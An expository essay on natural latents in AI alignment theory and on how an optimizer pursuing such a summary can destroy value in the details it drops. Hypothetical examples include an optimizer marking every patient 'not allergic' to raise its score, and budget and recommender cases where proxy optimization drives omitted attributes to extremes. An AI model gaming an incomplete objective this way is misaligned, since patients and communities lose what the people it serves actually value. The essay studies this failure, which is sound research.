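# Value in the details that natural abstractions leave out

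## Natural latents and the idea of pointing a goal at one

A natural latent is a summary of a system with two properties: it can be worked out from any one part of the system, and it accounts for everything the parts have in common. The usual example is the temperature of a gas. Any small region of the gas gives the same reading, and once we know that reading, the molecules in one region provide no further information about the molecules in another. *Natural Latents* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) gives the idea its current mathematical form. Wentworth and Lorell work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want. Natural latents are the leading attempt to define natural abstractions, the high-level concepts that we would expect many different minds to arrive at. Natural latents appeal to people who want to specify a machine's goal because a goal has to refer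 to something, and it could refer to a concept that humans and machines both hold.

### Entropy and conditional entropy

The definition uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about something. An unseen toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the same as a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because the guess "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities P(x), the entropy H(X) is the average of −log₂ P(x).

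Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Suppose two people watch the same fair coin land, then go to separate rooms, where each tosses their own fair coin and writes both results in a notebook. Each notebook has an entropy of two bits. Someone who has read one notebook knows the shared toss but not the private toss in the other room, so the conditional entropy of the other notebook is one bit. The conditional entropy of the shared toss given either notebook is zero, because either notebook determines the shared toss. In the literature on natural latents, one thing is "approximately determined" by another when its conditional entropy given the other is close to zero, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* spells out.

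### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell start from a probabilistic model of some part of the world. The model contains observables, written X1, X2, ..., Xn, which are the parts the summary has to cover. It also contains latents, which are variables that help explain the observables without being among them, such as a temperature or a coin's bias. An observable can be large or complex, such as a whole region of space or a long stretch of time. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separated in space or time.

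A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent of one another once one knows Λ:

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ).

In the notebook example, the shared toss mediates because once it is known, only the private tosses are left, and those are independent of each other. Real systems rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε. They measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true distribution and the one given by the product formula. With two observables, the error is the number of bits of information that X1 still carries about X2 once Λ is known.

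*Redundancy* is the condition that each observable alone determines the latent, so there are functions f1, ..., fn with Λ = fi(Xi) for every i. The approximate form requires H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every i. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, any one of which is enough to recover the bicycle's colour.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or approximately. Either condition alone is trivial to meet. A constant is redundant over any observables, and a complete copy of all the observables always mediates between them. Meeting both is hard because the latent must contain whatever the parts share and nothing that only one part reveals.

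Sometimes no good natural latent exists. Suppose two records of a coin toss agree nine times in ten, and a misprint in one leaves no trace in the other. A constant latent leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. A latent that copies the first record mediates perfectly, but the second record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) uses constants and copies of this kind as simple upper bounds on the best latent's error. In this case no latent does better than the copy, and with 0.47 bits of error on a one-bit quantity, the copy is hardly a natural latent. For two observables, an exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X1 always equals some feature of X2 and the two observables are independent given that feature. The first entries of the two notebooks pass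 this test, but most interesting cases pass it only approximately.

### The gas and the die

A box of gas shows why one might expect such summaries to arise in nature. Molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their speeds. Even a superintelligent observer starts with some uncertainty. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, argues that after a short time this chaos wipes out all information useful for predicting the gas except its total energy (or equivalently its temperature), number of particles and volume. Suppose the observables are chunks of the gas some distance apart, each containing a great many molecules. Every chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are nearly independent, which is mediation. Wentworth and Lorell present this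 as an intuitive example and do not prove it, but the physics behind it is standard. The abstraction is called natural because the argument relies on facts about the gas and almost none about the observer.

If we roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, the rolls are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy fails if each roll counts as a separate observable. Any 999 rolls give a good estimate of the bias, but redundancy requires each observable to give one alone, and a single roll carries almost no information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. Each half yields about the same estimate, so the bias is an approximate natural latent over the two halves. Whether a quantity is a natural latent thus depends on how one divides the world into observables.

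### Two theorems

The first of the two main results is that if a latent Λ mediates between the observables, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′. With two observables, for example, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so Λ must contain any information they share. Each of them alone determines Λ′, so they share the information in Λ′, and Λ must contain it too.

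Errors in the two conditions lead to a bounded error in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then doing the same with a second batch of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches. The median is approximately redundant, since the two batches nearly always have the same median. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the median could plausibly be either heads or tails. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within twice 0.058 bits, or about 0.12 bits.

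If a latent is both a mediator and redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables must therefore determine each other, so they are the same variable up to relabeling. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a separate, shorter algebraic proof of the underlying theorem.

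The second result concerns when one agent's latents can be translated into another's. Alice and Bob each have a model of the world. Their models make identical predictions about X1 and X2, and each has latents that mediate between the two, but the latents may look nothing alike. For example, Alice may think of a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice would like a guarantee that her latent is a function of any such latent Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" follows directly from the first theorem. For the "only if", X1 itself mediates between X1 and X2, since someone who already knows X1 has nothing left to learn about it from X2, and the same holds for X2. Bob could therefore use either one as his latent. For the guarantee to hold in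 both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that both agents agree exactly about the observables and split the world into the same X1 and X2. It shows that Bob's latents contain the information in Alice's, not that Bob already has a concept corresponding to hers. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that many minds will use natural latents in practice. They reason that a system that must predict one part of the world from another with limited bandwidth has reason to store the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input has reason to track the largest redundant latent.

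The evidence on whether different minds converge on similar abstractions is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must have most of a concept before they learn the word for it, because they need only a handful of examples. They also point out that engineers have succeeded in merging separately trained neural networks. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, an earlier summary and critique of the research programme, cite similar findings for image networks, but also studies in which networks with the same architecture, fed the same data in the same order, ended up with different internal representations. They distinguish the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Natural latents belong to the second claim, so they could be the wrong formalism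 even if minds do converge.

### The state of the theory

Until August 2026 there was a gap in the foundations. The definition above is the *deterministic* one, in which each observable nearly settles the value of the latent. An older, *stochastic* definition keeps mediation but weakens redundancy, requiring only that once one has seen either observable, the other adds almost nothing about the latent, which may remain uncertain. A commenter on one of the research posts gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether one's skin has goose pimples. The mirror gives a rough idea of the temperature, and the skin adds nothing to it, so the exact temperature remains unknown. Most latents that people find interesting are stochastic in this way. Even the die's exact bias is a continuous number that 500 rolls can only narrow down. A deterministic counterpart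 would be coarser. In the bathroom, it would be whether the room is above or below the fogging point (assuming the skin reacts at about the same temperature).

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors not much larger. With zero error this is easy to show, since one can strip out the random part of the latent, but they were stuck on the approximate case for months. They offered a cash bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). After about twenty hours of trying to tighten its bounds, Harwood and Gillen found that one of the proof's transformations, which was supposed to increase the error only slightly, could increase it without limit. The announcement now opens with a notice that the step was invalid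 and that Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it. Harwood and Gillen kept looking for a counterexample to the conjecture and found none. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

Lorell (2026) proved the conjecture in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, after spending about a month using large language models to build the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. For any two finite observables, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant C times the total error of any stochastic one. Lorell's constant was 1,771, and he published no version of the proof in ordinary prose. With a constant that large, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at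 most about 17.7 bits, which is no constraint on a small system. Contributors to the discussion that followed reported machine-checked proofs that lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, and another that it cannot be lower than about 1.95. One of them had independently written out the conjecture in Lean before Lorell's post appeared, and confirmed that the proof settles that version too, so the computer is unlikely to have proved a subtly different statement. A reported extension covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

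The two theorems of the 2025 paper never depended on the faulty proof, because they concern deterministic latents. The new result gives some assurance that restricting attention to deterministic latents loses little generality, though how little will depend on the constant's final value. Other theorists have generalised the agreement result. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation splits a model into many latents, each attached to the group of observables it influences. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) derives the agreement between natural latents as a special case of his theorem.

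### Pointing a goal at a natural abstraction

People's goals are about friends, trees and theatre, which people cared about long before anyone knew of the quantum fields that make them up. The inputs to human values are latents in human models of the world. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the resulting difficulty, which alignment researchers call the pointers problem. To pursue a human goal, a machine needs more than a record of how humans use the word. It needs an internal counterpart of the human concept, and it has to pursue that counterpart.

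Natural latents offer a way to look for the counterpart. Suppose a person's concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and a neural network makes the same predictions about those parts. By the first theorem, any variables inside the network that mediate between the parts must encode the concept, possibly along with other things. If a researcher finds internal activations that mediate between the parts and can also be estimated from either part alone, they have found the concept, up to a change of notation. The researcher can then connect the machine's goal to those activations. This is roughly the hope in Wentworth's research plan. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) proposes first to understand abstraction well enough to interpret neural networks reliably, then to search a network's concepts for a good target, and then to "Retarget the Search". The last step assumes that the system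 contains a general search process whose target can be replaced.

Wentworth and his collaborators treat natural latents as a low-level tool, and expect everyday concepts such as cars or trees to be more complicated structures built from several of them. Wentworth's 2025 update calls natural latents a "major foothold" and lists open problems, including how minds represent the information that natural latents pick out and how to reconstruct a plausible low-level state from a high-level summary. The claim that the things people value are natural abstractions is a further one, and it is contested. Jenner and colleagues consider it an especially fortunate case if that claim is true, since even crude alignment methods might then work.

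Suppose, though, that the tools are finished and a powerful optimizer (any process that searches for states of the world that score high on a given objective) pursues a natural latent exactly as its designers intended. The latent contains only information that can be recovered from each part of the system, and some of what people value may lie elsewhere, such as in what one person feels or in a fact that survives in a single record. Can the optimizer then make the summary perfect while that value is lost, and if so, is there a practical remedy?

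## What a natural latent keeps and what it drops

How much of a system an optimizer could destroy without disturbing a natural latent depends on how much the latent leaves out. For an exact natural latent, a short equation gives the amount left out.

### The accounting identity

Write X for all the observables X1, ..., Xn together, and Λ for an exact natural latent over them. Redundancy makes Λ a function of any single observable, and so of X. Someone who knows X already knows Λ, so H(X) equals H(X, Λ), the entropy of the observables and the latent taken together. The joint entropy of two things is the entropy of one plus the conditional entropy of the other, which gives

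H(X) = H(Λ) + H(X | Λ).

Mediation makes the observables independent of one another given Λ, and the entropies of independent things add. The last term therefore splits into one piece for each observable:

H(X) = H(Λ) + H(X1 | Λ) + ... + H(Xn | Λ).

H(Λ) is what the latent keeps. Everything else is dropped detail, meaning whatever remains uncertain about the observables once one knows the latent.

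Three records each hold the same 3-bit code and 5 random bits of their own, independent of the code and of the other records. Each record has 8 bits of entropy. The three entropies add up to 24 bits, but that counts the code three times, so the total is 18. The code is an exact natural latent, since it can be read from any record and the records are independent given the code. Each record has 5 bits left over, so the identity gives 18 = 3 + 5 + 5 + 5. The latent keeps 3 bits and drops 15. With a hundred such records the total would be 503 bits, and the latent would still keep 3.

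Changing the summary slightly makes it worse. If it leaves out one bit of the code, that bit still appears in all three records, so they are no longer independent given the summary, and the mediation error is 2 bits (three copies of the bit, minus the one bit they jointly contain). If it contains the whole code and one private bit of record 1, records 2 and 3 give no information about that private bit, and the redundancy errors add up to 2 bits. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes the general pattern. Among the best available summaries, raising the summary's entropy lowers the mediation error and raises the redundancy error, and a natural latent exists where both can be small at once.

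The same source derives a version of the identity that holds for any latent, natural or not:

H(X) = I(X; Λ) + H(X1 | Λ) + ... + H(Xn | Λ) − (mediation error).

Here I(X; Λ) is the mutual information between X and Λ, the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It replaces H(Λ) because an inexact latent may contain information unrelated to the observables, such as the result of an extra die roll. The subtracted term corrects for information that the observables still share given Λ, which the sum counts more than once. For the three records and a constant latent, the equation becomes 18 = 0 + 24 − 6. When the errors are small, the identity for exact latents is nearly right.

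### Resampling

Wentworth reached much the same division earlier using a different method. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he starts with a value for every observable, picks one observable at random, and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others. He repeats this many times. Redundant information is the information about the original values that remains in the final ones. Jenner and colleagues quantify it as the mutual information between the start and the limit of the process.

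Suppose all three records contain the code 101, and the process discards record 1 first. The new record 1 also gets the code 101, because records 2 and 3 still have it. They have no information about record 1's 5 private bits, so the process chooses new ones by coin toss. Next it might discard record 3, restore the code from the other two records, and toss coins for new private bits. On average, it takes five or six steps to replace every record at least once. By then all 15 private bits are new, and only the 3-bit code remains from the original records.

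Resampling replaces the details with others that are equally typical, so the records contain as much information as before. Nobody would notice the change in a gas, but it is a loss to anyone who cared about the particular person record 2 described.

Information survives resampling indefinitely only if the copying is perfect. Wentworth's example is a coin and a slip of paper that records how it landed. If the slip is always right, each can be redrawn from the other without error, so the result is never lost. If the slip is wrong one time in ten, every redraw can introduce an error. After five rounds of redrawing both, the coin matches its original face only about 55% of the time, and after a hundred rounds essentially no information about that face remains.

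Most real quantities are not copied perfectly, so they drift. Suppose a stick's length is measured many times, each time to within about a millimetre. Each round of resampling redraws the length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length, which moves their average slightly. With 10,000 measurements, the average moves about a hundredth of a millimetre in one round, roughly a tenth of a millimetre over a hundred rounds, and a centimetre or more over a million. The length is therefore redundant information only over a limited number of rounds, and that number grows with the number of measurements. Whether a natural latent keeps or drops a quantity like this is a matter of degree.

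In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell later used a one-step version that redraws every observable at once, each from the original values of the others. With the three records, this produces a new set with the old code and 15 new private bits, so the new set reveals only the code about the original records. They prove that for three or more observables, if a good natural latent exists, the redrawn set is also a natural latent, with an error at most a fixed multiple of that latent's error. The method can therefore find natural latents without anyone guessing them first, and it can show that a system has no good one.

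### What the dropped detail contains

Most dropped detail is noise that nobody would miss, such as the exact velocity of a molecule in one corner of a box of gas or the rattling of a single atom in a gear. Jenner and colleagues explain why the natural abstractions programme expects most information to be like this. Physical interactions are local, so information can reach a distant place only by passing through many intermediate steps. Each step adds noise from influences that an observer is not tracking, and chaos amplifies the noise. Little information gets far enough to appear in many places, and what does is mostly the kind of thing people already have words for, such as temperature.

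Dropped detail also includes facts that only one part holds. Suppose the three records are medical files, and one private bit in record 2 shows whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, while another shows whether the clerk's pen left a smudge. Both bits are distributed like fair coin tosses and appear in no other record, so swapping them would not change the probability distribution over the records. The definition of a natural latent depends only on that distribution and its division into parts, so it cannot treat the allergy differently from the smudge. All 5 bits of detail in record 2 count equally in the identity, even if the patient's life depends on one of them.

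Other facts can't be learned from any one part alone. Suppose two switches at either end of a corridor control a lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the exclusive-or of the two switches. If someone sets each switch by tossing a fair coin, the position of one switch provides no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. Since the switches are independent, a constant mediates between them, and it is trivially readable from each. The natural latent over the two switches is therefore constant. It keeps nothing and drops 2 bits, one for each switch, and the lamp's state is lost with them. Whether two people have independently made the same choice is a fact of this kind, and people sometimes care more about such a match than about either choice.

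Partial information decomposition, a method for splitting up the information that several sources give about a target, classifies these cases as redundant information (available from every source), unique information (available from only one) and synergistic information (available only from a combination). If the target is whether the lamp is on, the two switches provide one bit of synergistic information and no redundant or unique information.

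The method has no agreed general way to measure these quantities. Jenner and colleagues note that researchers proposed several reasonable requirements for a measure of redundancy, then proved that no measure can meet them all. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) gives simple examples in which the common and private parts of the information cannot be isolated. Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that he does not find the decomposition useful because it deals with small systems, where he does not expect any measure of redundancy to have the properties he wants. The accounting identity avoids the problem because it does not involve a target. It gives the amount of dropped detail in each part, but it cannot show which facts depend on combining the parts.

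### Readable from each part, or from all parts but one

If we treat the lamp as a third observable alongside the two switches, the total information is still 2 bits, because any two of the three determine the third. But the natural latent now depends on how we define redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of this condition. Their 2025 paper uses the *strong* version, under which each observable alone must determine the latent. Their first full account of the mathematics used the *weak* version, under which the observables that remain after leaving out any one must determine the latent. With two observables the versions are the same, because leaving out one leaves one. With three or more, they can differ.

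Under the strong condition, a latent over the switches and the lamp must be a function of each switch alone. The switches are independent, so the latent can only be a constant, which carries no information. But a constant does not mediate, because the lamp depends on the two switches taken together, and the mediation error is one bit. Therefore, no exact natural latent exists.

Any two of the three observables determine the third, so a complete copy of the system can be read from all parts but one, as the weak condition requires. A complete copy always mediates, so the natural latent under this condition is the whole system and keeps both bits.

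Resampling one observable at a time agrees with the weak condition. With only the two switches, each redraw is a fresh coin toss, so redrawing both erases their original positions. With the lamp included, those positions are preserved. If the lamp is on and the second switch is down, for example, the first switch must be up, so redrawing it returns the same position. Jenner and colleagues point out that one usually wants information that is present in many places, which calls for redrawing several observables at once. Redrawing the first switch and the lamp together makes the switch's new position random, because the second switch alone doesn't determine it. Repeating this with different pairs eventually erases both original positions.

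The gap between the two conditions is also wide for ordinary measurements. Wentworth and Lorell tested their resampling method on 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity. Given any 23 of them, the remaining one adds 0.03 bits of information about the quantity. Given one, the other 23 add about 2.14 bits. The quantity therefore nearly satisfies the weak condition but is far from satisfying the strong one. Grouping the measurements into two halves, as they do with the rolls of a die, would reduce the strong error.

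Wentworth and Lorell now mostly require the strong condition because it gives much tighter bounds on errors. But nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, so when the parts are single atoms, the strong condition drops the fact that they make up a dog. The weak condition keeps that fact, along with any other fact that survives the loss of one atom, and many of those are not abstractions in any ordinary sense. Everyday concepts seem to need a condition in between, such as being readable from most large chunks. Such a condition is hard to state because, as the exclusive-or shows, information can be absent from every small group of parts and fully present in slightly larger ones.

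### Gács and Körner's common information

Peter Gács and János Körner asked a similar question in 1973. The documentation of dit, a software library for information theory, explains their answer as a game. Several players each see one variable. They know the joint probabilities but may not communicate, and they must all write down the same symbol every time. The Gács–Körner common information is the greatest entropy their shared symbol can have, which is the size of the largest summary that satisfies the strong condition exactly. Players who each see one of the three records can write down the code, so their common information is 3 bits. Players who each see one switch can only agree on a fixed symbol, so their common information is zero, and adding a third player who sees the lamp does not change this.

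A natural latent must also mediate, which the game does not require. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains this for two variables using a second quantity, from Aaron Wyner (1975), which is the least information a latent must contain about the pair to make them independent given the latent. Gács and Körner's quantity is at most the mutual information, which is at most Wyner's quantity. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

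Slight noise is enough to make these quantities differ. Suppose we have a fair bit and a copy of it, and we replace the copy with an independent random bit one time in a hundred. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 to 0, because the game requires certain agreement and the players can no longer be certain of agreeing on anything. For the earlier pair of coin records that agree nine times in ten, the Gács–Körner common information is 0, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's quantity is 0.873 bits. A summary of what the two records have in common could therefore keep nothing if it must be exactly redundant, or nearly 60% of the pair's roughly 1.47 bits if it must mediate exactly.

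A further result limits how far anyone can reduce the errors. For any two observables and any latent, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the equation

I(X2; Λ | X1) + I(X1; Λ | X2) = I(X; Λ) − I(X1; X2) + (mediation error).

The left side is what each observable adds about the latent for someone who already has the other. If the latent mediates exactly, this equals whatever the latent contains beyond the information that the observables share. Suppose the observables are two long runs of rolls of the same die, and the latent is the die's exact bias. Someone who has seen one run would learn about half a bit more about the bias from the other, however long the runs are, because a second run of equal length halves the variance of the estimate. Rounding off the bias reduces the error on the left side but increases the mediation error. So in approximate cases, whether the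 latent should keep or drop some of the information depends on which of these two errors one would rather accept.

### Parts, scale and level

Every calculation so far has assumed a division of the world into observables, and a different division can change whether a natural latent keeps or drops the same fact. Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles on a line whose positions are either both positive or both negative. If the observables are the two positions, the sign is redundant, because either particle reveals it. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles instead. This description contains the same information, but only the centre reveals the sign, so a summary of what the centre and the separation share would drop it.

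Adding a copy can also change the result. Suppose somebody photocopies record 2 and treats the copy as a fourth observable. The copy contains nothing new, so the total stays at 18 bits. Under the weak condition, the natural latent now includes record 2's private bits, because those bits remain available whichever record is left out. It keeps 8 bits and drops 10. Under the strong condition, an exact natural latent no longer exists. Records 1 and 3 do not reveal record 2's private bits, so the latent cannot include them, but if it leaves them out, record 2 and its photocopy still share those 5 bits.

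Rewriting a single record in another alphabet changes no entropies, because entropy depends only on probabilities. But problems arise when a new description mixes, merges or duplicates parts. Jenner and colleagues say that many practical cases may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they call this extremely speculative and add that there is no good theory for finding the right variables.

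What a natural latent keeps also depends on the distance between the parts it summarizes. In Wentworth's account of a spinning gear, averaging the motion of the roughly one hundred atoms in a patch of surface about a nanometre across gives a reasonably precise estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. The rotation speed is therefore redundant across patches, and the summary keeps it. The vibrations of individual atoms are local, but neighbouring patches share some vibration, so a summary of two adjacent patches would have to include more than a summary of two patches on opposite sides of the gear.

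The summary loses even more as the observables move further apart. Jenner and colleagues point out that someone in another galaxy could learn nothing about the gear's speed, because noise would wash it out along the way. If one observable is the gearbox and the other is a region of that galaxy, the speed is a private detail of the gearbox. The same holds for distance in time, and no trace of the rotation will be left at the heat death of the universe. Jenner and colleagues raise this partly as a criticism of Wentworth's *Telephone Theorem*, which concludes that when information passes through an endless series of layers, each piece is either perfectly preserved or completely lost in the limit. Most concepts that people use apply well short of that limit. They consider it an open question whether the levels of abstraction in between are cleanly separated or continuous.

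A detail that is private at one level may be part of a natural latent at the level below. A summary of the patches of one bicycle photograph keeps the bicycle's colour, but a summary of what photographs of many different bicycles share drops it, because each bicycle's colour appears in only one photograph. Similarly, if every page of record 2 repeats the record's 5 private bits along with the code, the natural latent over its pages contains all 8 bits, although the latent over the three records still contains only 3. Dividing the observables into finer parts can therefore recover some private details, but not the allergy if the clerk wrote it down only once. The allergy is then private to one page, and if we divide the page into lines, it is private to one line.

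## How an optimizer can satisfy the summary and destroy the value

Suppose an optimizer's score is some function g(Λ) of a natural latent, while what people care about, V(Λ, D), also depends on the dropped detail D. All states with the same value of the latent get the same score, even if people would give a great deal to have one rather than another. The *value range* at a latent value λ measures how much is at stake:

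R(λ) = (highest V among the possible states with Λ = λ) − (lowest V among them).

The three records that share a 3-bit code and hold 5 random bits each have 2^18, or 262,144, possible states together, and 32,768 of those states contain the code 101. A score based on the latent distinguishes only the eight codes. If nobody cares about the private bits, every value range is zero and eight scores are enough. But if a patient's penicillin allergy is stored only in one private bit, the value range R(101) is at least the difference between a safe prescription and a fatal one, and an optimizer can get the highest score with either prescription.

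An optimizer can destroy the value in the details while both natural latent conditions hold exactly. If it sets every private bit to zero, each record still reveals the code, and the records are still independent given the code, because constants are independent of everything. An optimizer could also break the summary, for example by copying one record's private bits into another, so that the records share more than the code. If it never does that, any loss it causes occurs while the summary still holds.

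### Three ways for value to depend on a detail

Suppose each of a hundred such records is the medical file of a different patient on a ward. The shared code identifies the infection they all have, and one private bit in each file shows whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Each patient independently has a 50% chance of being allergic.

The ward's pharmacist has to order an alternative drug for the allergic patients, so she needs to know roughly how many there are. The number is nearly always between 40 and 60, and if somebody resampled all the allergy bits, her order would be about as good as before. Not knowing the details does her no harm on average, as long as they stay as they usually are. If v(λ) is the average of V over the usual details at λ, an optimizer that maximizes v(Λ) and leaves the details as they usually are achieves the best average that anyone could without seeing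 or controlling them, however large the value range is.

Suppose an optimizer marks every patient "not allergic", perhaps because leaving the box empty is quicker and the time saved raises its score. The pharmacist orders no alternative drug, and about fifty patients who need it go without. A hundred files would all be marked "not allergic" by chance about once in 10^30 attempts, so the average v(λ) gave this case almost no weight. The pharmacist's interests are protected under ordinary variation in the details, but not when a search pushes those details to an extreme.

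The doctor treating the second patient needs that patient's own allergy bit. If someone replaces it with a coin toss, it will be wrong half the time, even though the ward's total is still typical. This kind of value is lost whenever the original detail is lost, however typical the replacement. The same is true of valuing a particular thing, such as wanting this very person to continue.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes these differences precise by defining an optimizer as something that takes a prior distribution over states, a target function and an optimizing power k, and returns a new distribution that concentrates on high-scoring states as k grows. One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's prior probability by e^(k × score) and rescales. If the score depends only on a latent, all states with the same latent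 value get the same multiplier, so the details keep their usual distribution. Suppose the code 101 scores 1 and the other seven codes score 0. At k = 10, the code is 101 with a probability above 99.9%, but all 15 private bits are still fair coin tosses, so this optimizer is safe for the pharmacist.

The definition also covers an optimizer that immediately puts all probability on one top-scoring state. That state could be any of the 32,768 with the code 101, including the one where every private bit is zero. The two optimizers pursue the latent equally well but treat the details differently.

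Even the Boltzmann formula gives only the probabilities of final states. An optimizer that never touches the private bits produces the same distribution as one that replaces them with new coin tosses. The pharmacist would do equally well with either optimizer, but the doctor could rely only on the one that leaves the bits alone.

### Why a search reaches the extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. He compared this to the story of King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

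The usual reason is that the variables draw on the same limited resource. Suppose a city has a budget of ten units. It spends a units on street lighting in every district and b units on a clinic in one district. A summary of what the districts have in common keeps a and drops b. People value both, with diminishing returns, so let the true value be ln a + ln b. The city currently spends two units on each, leaving six unspent, and an optimizer starts raising a.

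| Lighting (a) | Clinic (b) | True value (ln a + ln b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Up to a = 8, the optimizer spends idle money, so the clinic loses nothing and the true value doubles. Each increase in the score also raises the true value, which is 2.08 at a = 4 and 2.48 at a = 6. Checking more points in this phase would only add confidence, because an objective that omits the clinic and one that includes it both increase at each step. But the lighting is already overfunded, since the best use of the idle money would have been three units for each service, for a true value of 3.22.

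After a = 8, every additional unit of lighting comes out of the clinic. The true value falls below its starting point at about a = 9.58, when the optimizer has reached 96% of its highest possible score, and then falls faster and faster. Going from 9.9 to 9.99 lowers it by another 2.29, and each further tenfold cut to the clinic lowers it by about 2.3 more, so the loss has no limit.

A designer who foresaw this could set a target of exactly a = 5 instead of as much lighting as possible. That would stop the lighting from crowding out the clinic, but the optimizer would still have no reason to spend the other five units on the clinic. The true value would be 3.22 if the clinic happened to get all five, 2.30 if its funding stayed at 2, and −3.00 if it fell to 0.01.

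Anyone who knows the budget can work out from a = 9.9 that the clinic gets at most 0.1, so by then they can infer b almost exactly from the latent. The damage still occurs because the score does not depend on b.

### When an incomplete objective must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalize this pattern as a theorem. They describe a state of the world by L numbers, called attributes. People's true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A cost function, also continuous and strictly increasing, determines which states are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the machine's objective, the proxy utility. The machine then moves the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value. If the objective is a natural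 latent, the included attributes are those the latent keeps, and the others are the details it drops.

Their first result is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have ended.

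An unmentioned attribute at its floor is not always a disaster. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is arbitrarily bad. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exhaust the resources or reach a state worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimization eventually brings true utility down to u or below.

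The proof that compactness leads to disaster is short. If the set of states worth at least u is compact, one state in it has the highest proxy score. We can change that state by slightly lowering the unmentioned attribute and slightly raising a mentioned one, if the floor is low enough to allow this. The new state scores higher than every state in the set, so it is worth less than u. A machine whose score approaches the maximum possible must therefore leave the set, whatever route it takes.

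The city budget fits the model if we measure each service by the logarithm of its funding. True utility is then the sum of the two attributes, and the clinic's attribute falls without limit as its funding approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness that are easier to recognise. The conditions are that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of an additional unit never falls below some fixed positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. They illustrate overoptimization with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective. Overall utility rises, levels off and then drops, whichever two attributes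 they include.

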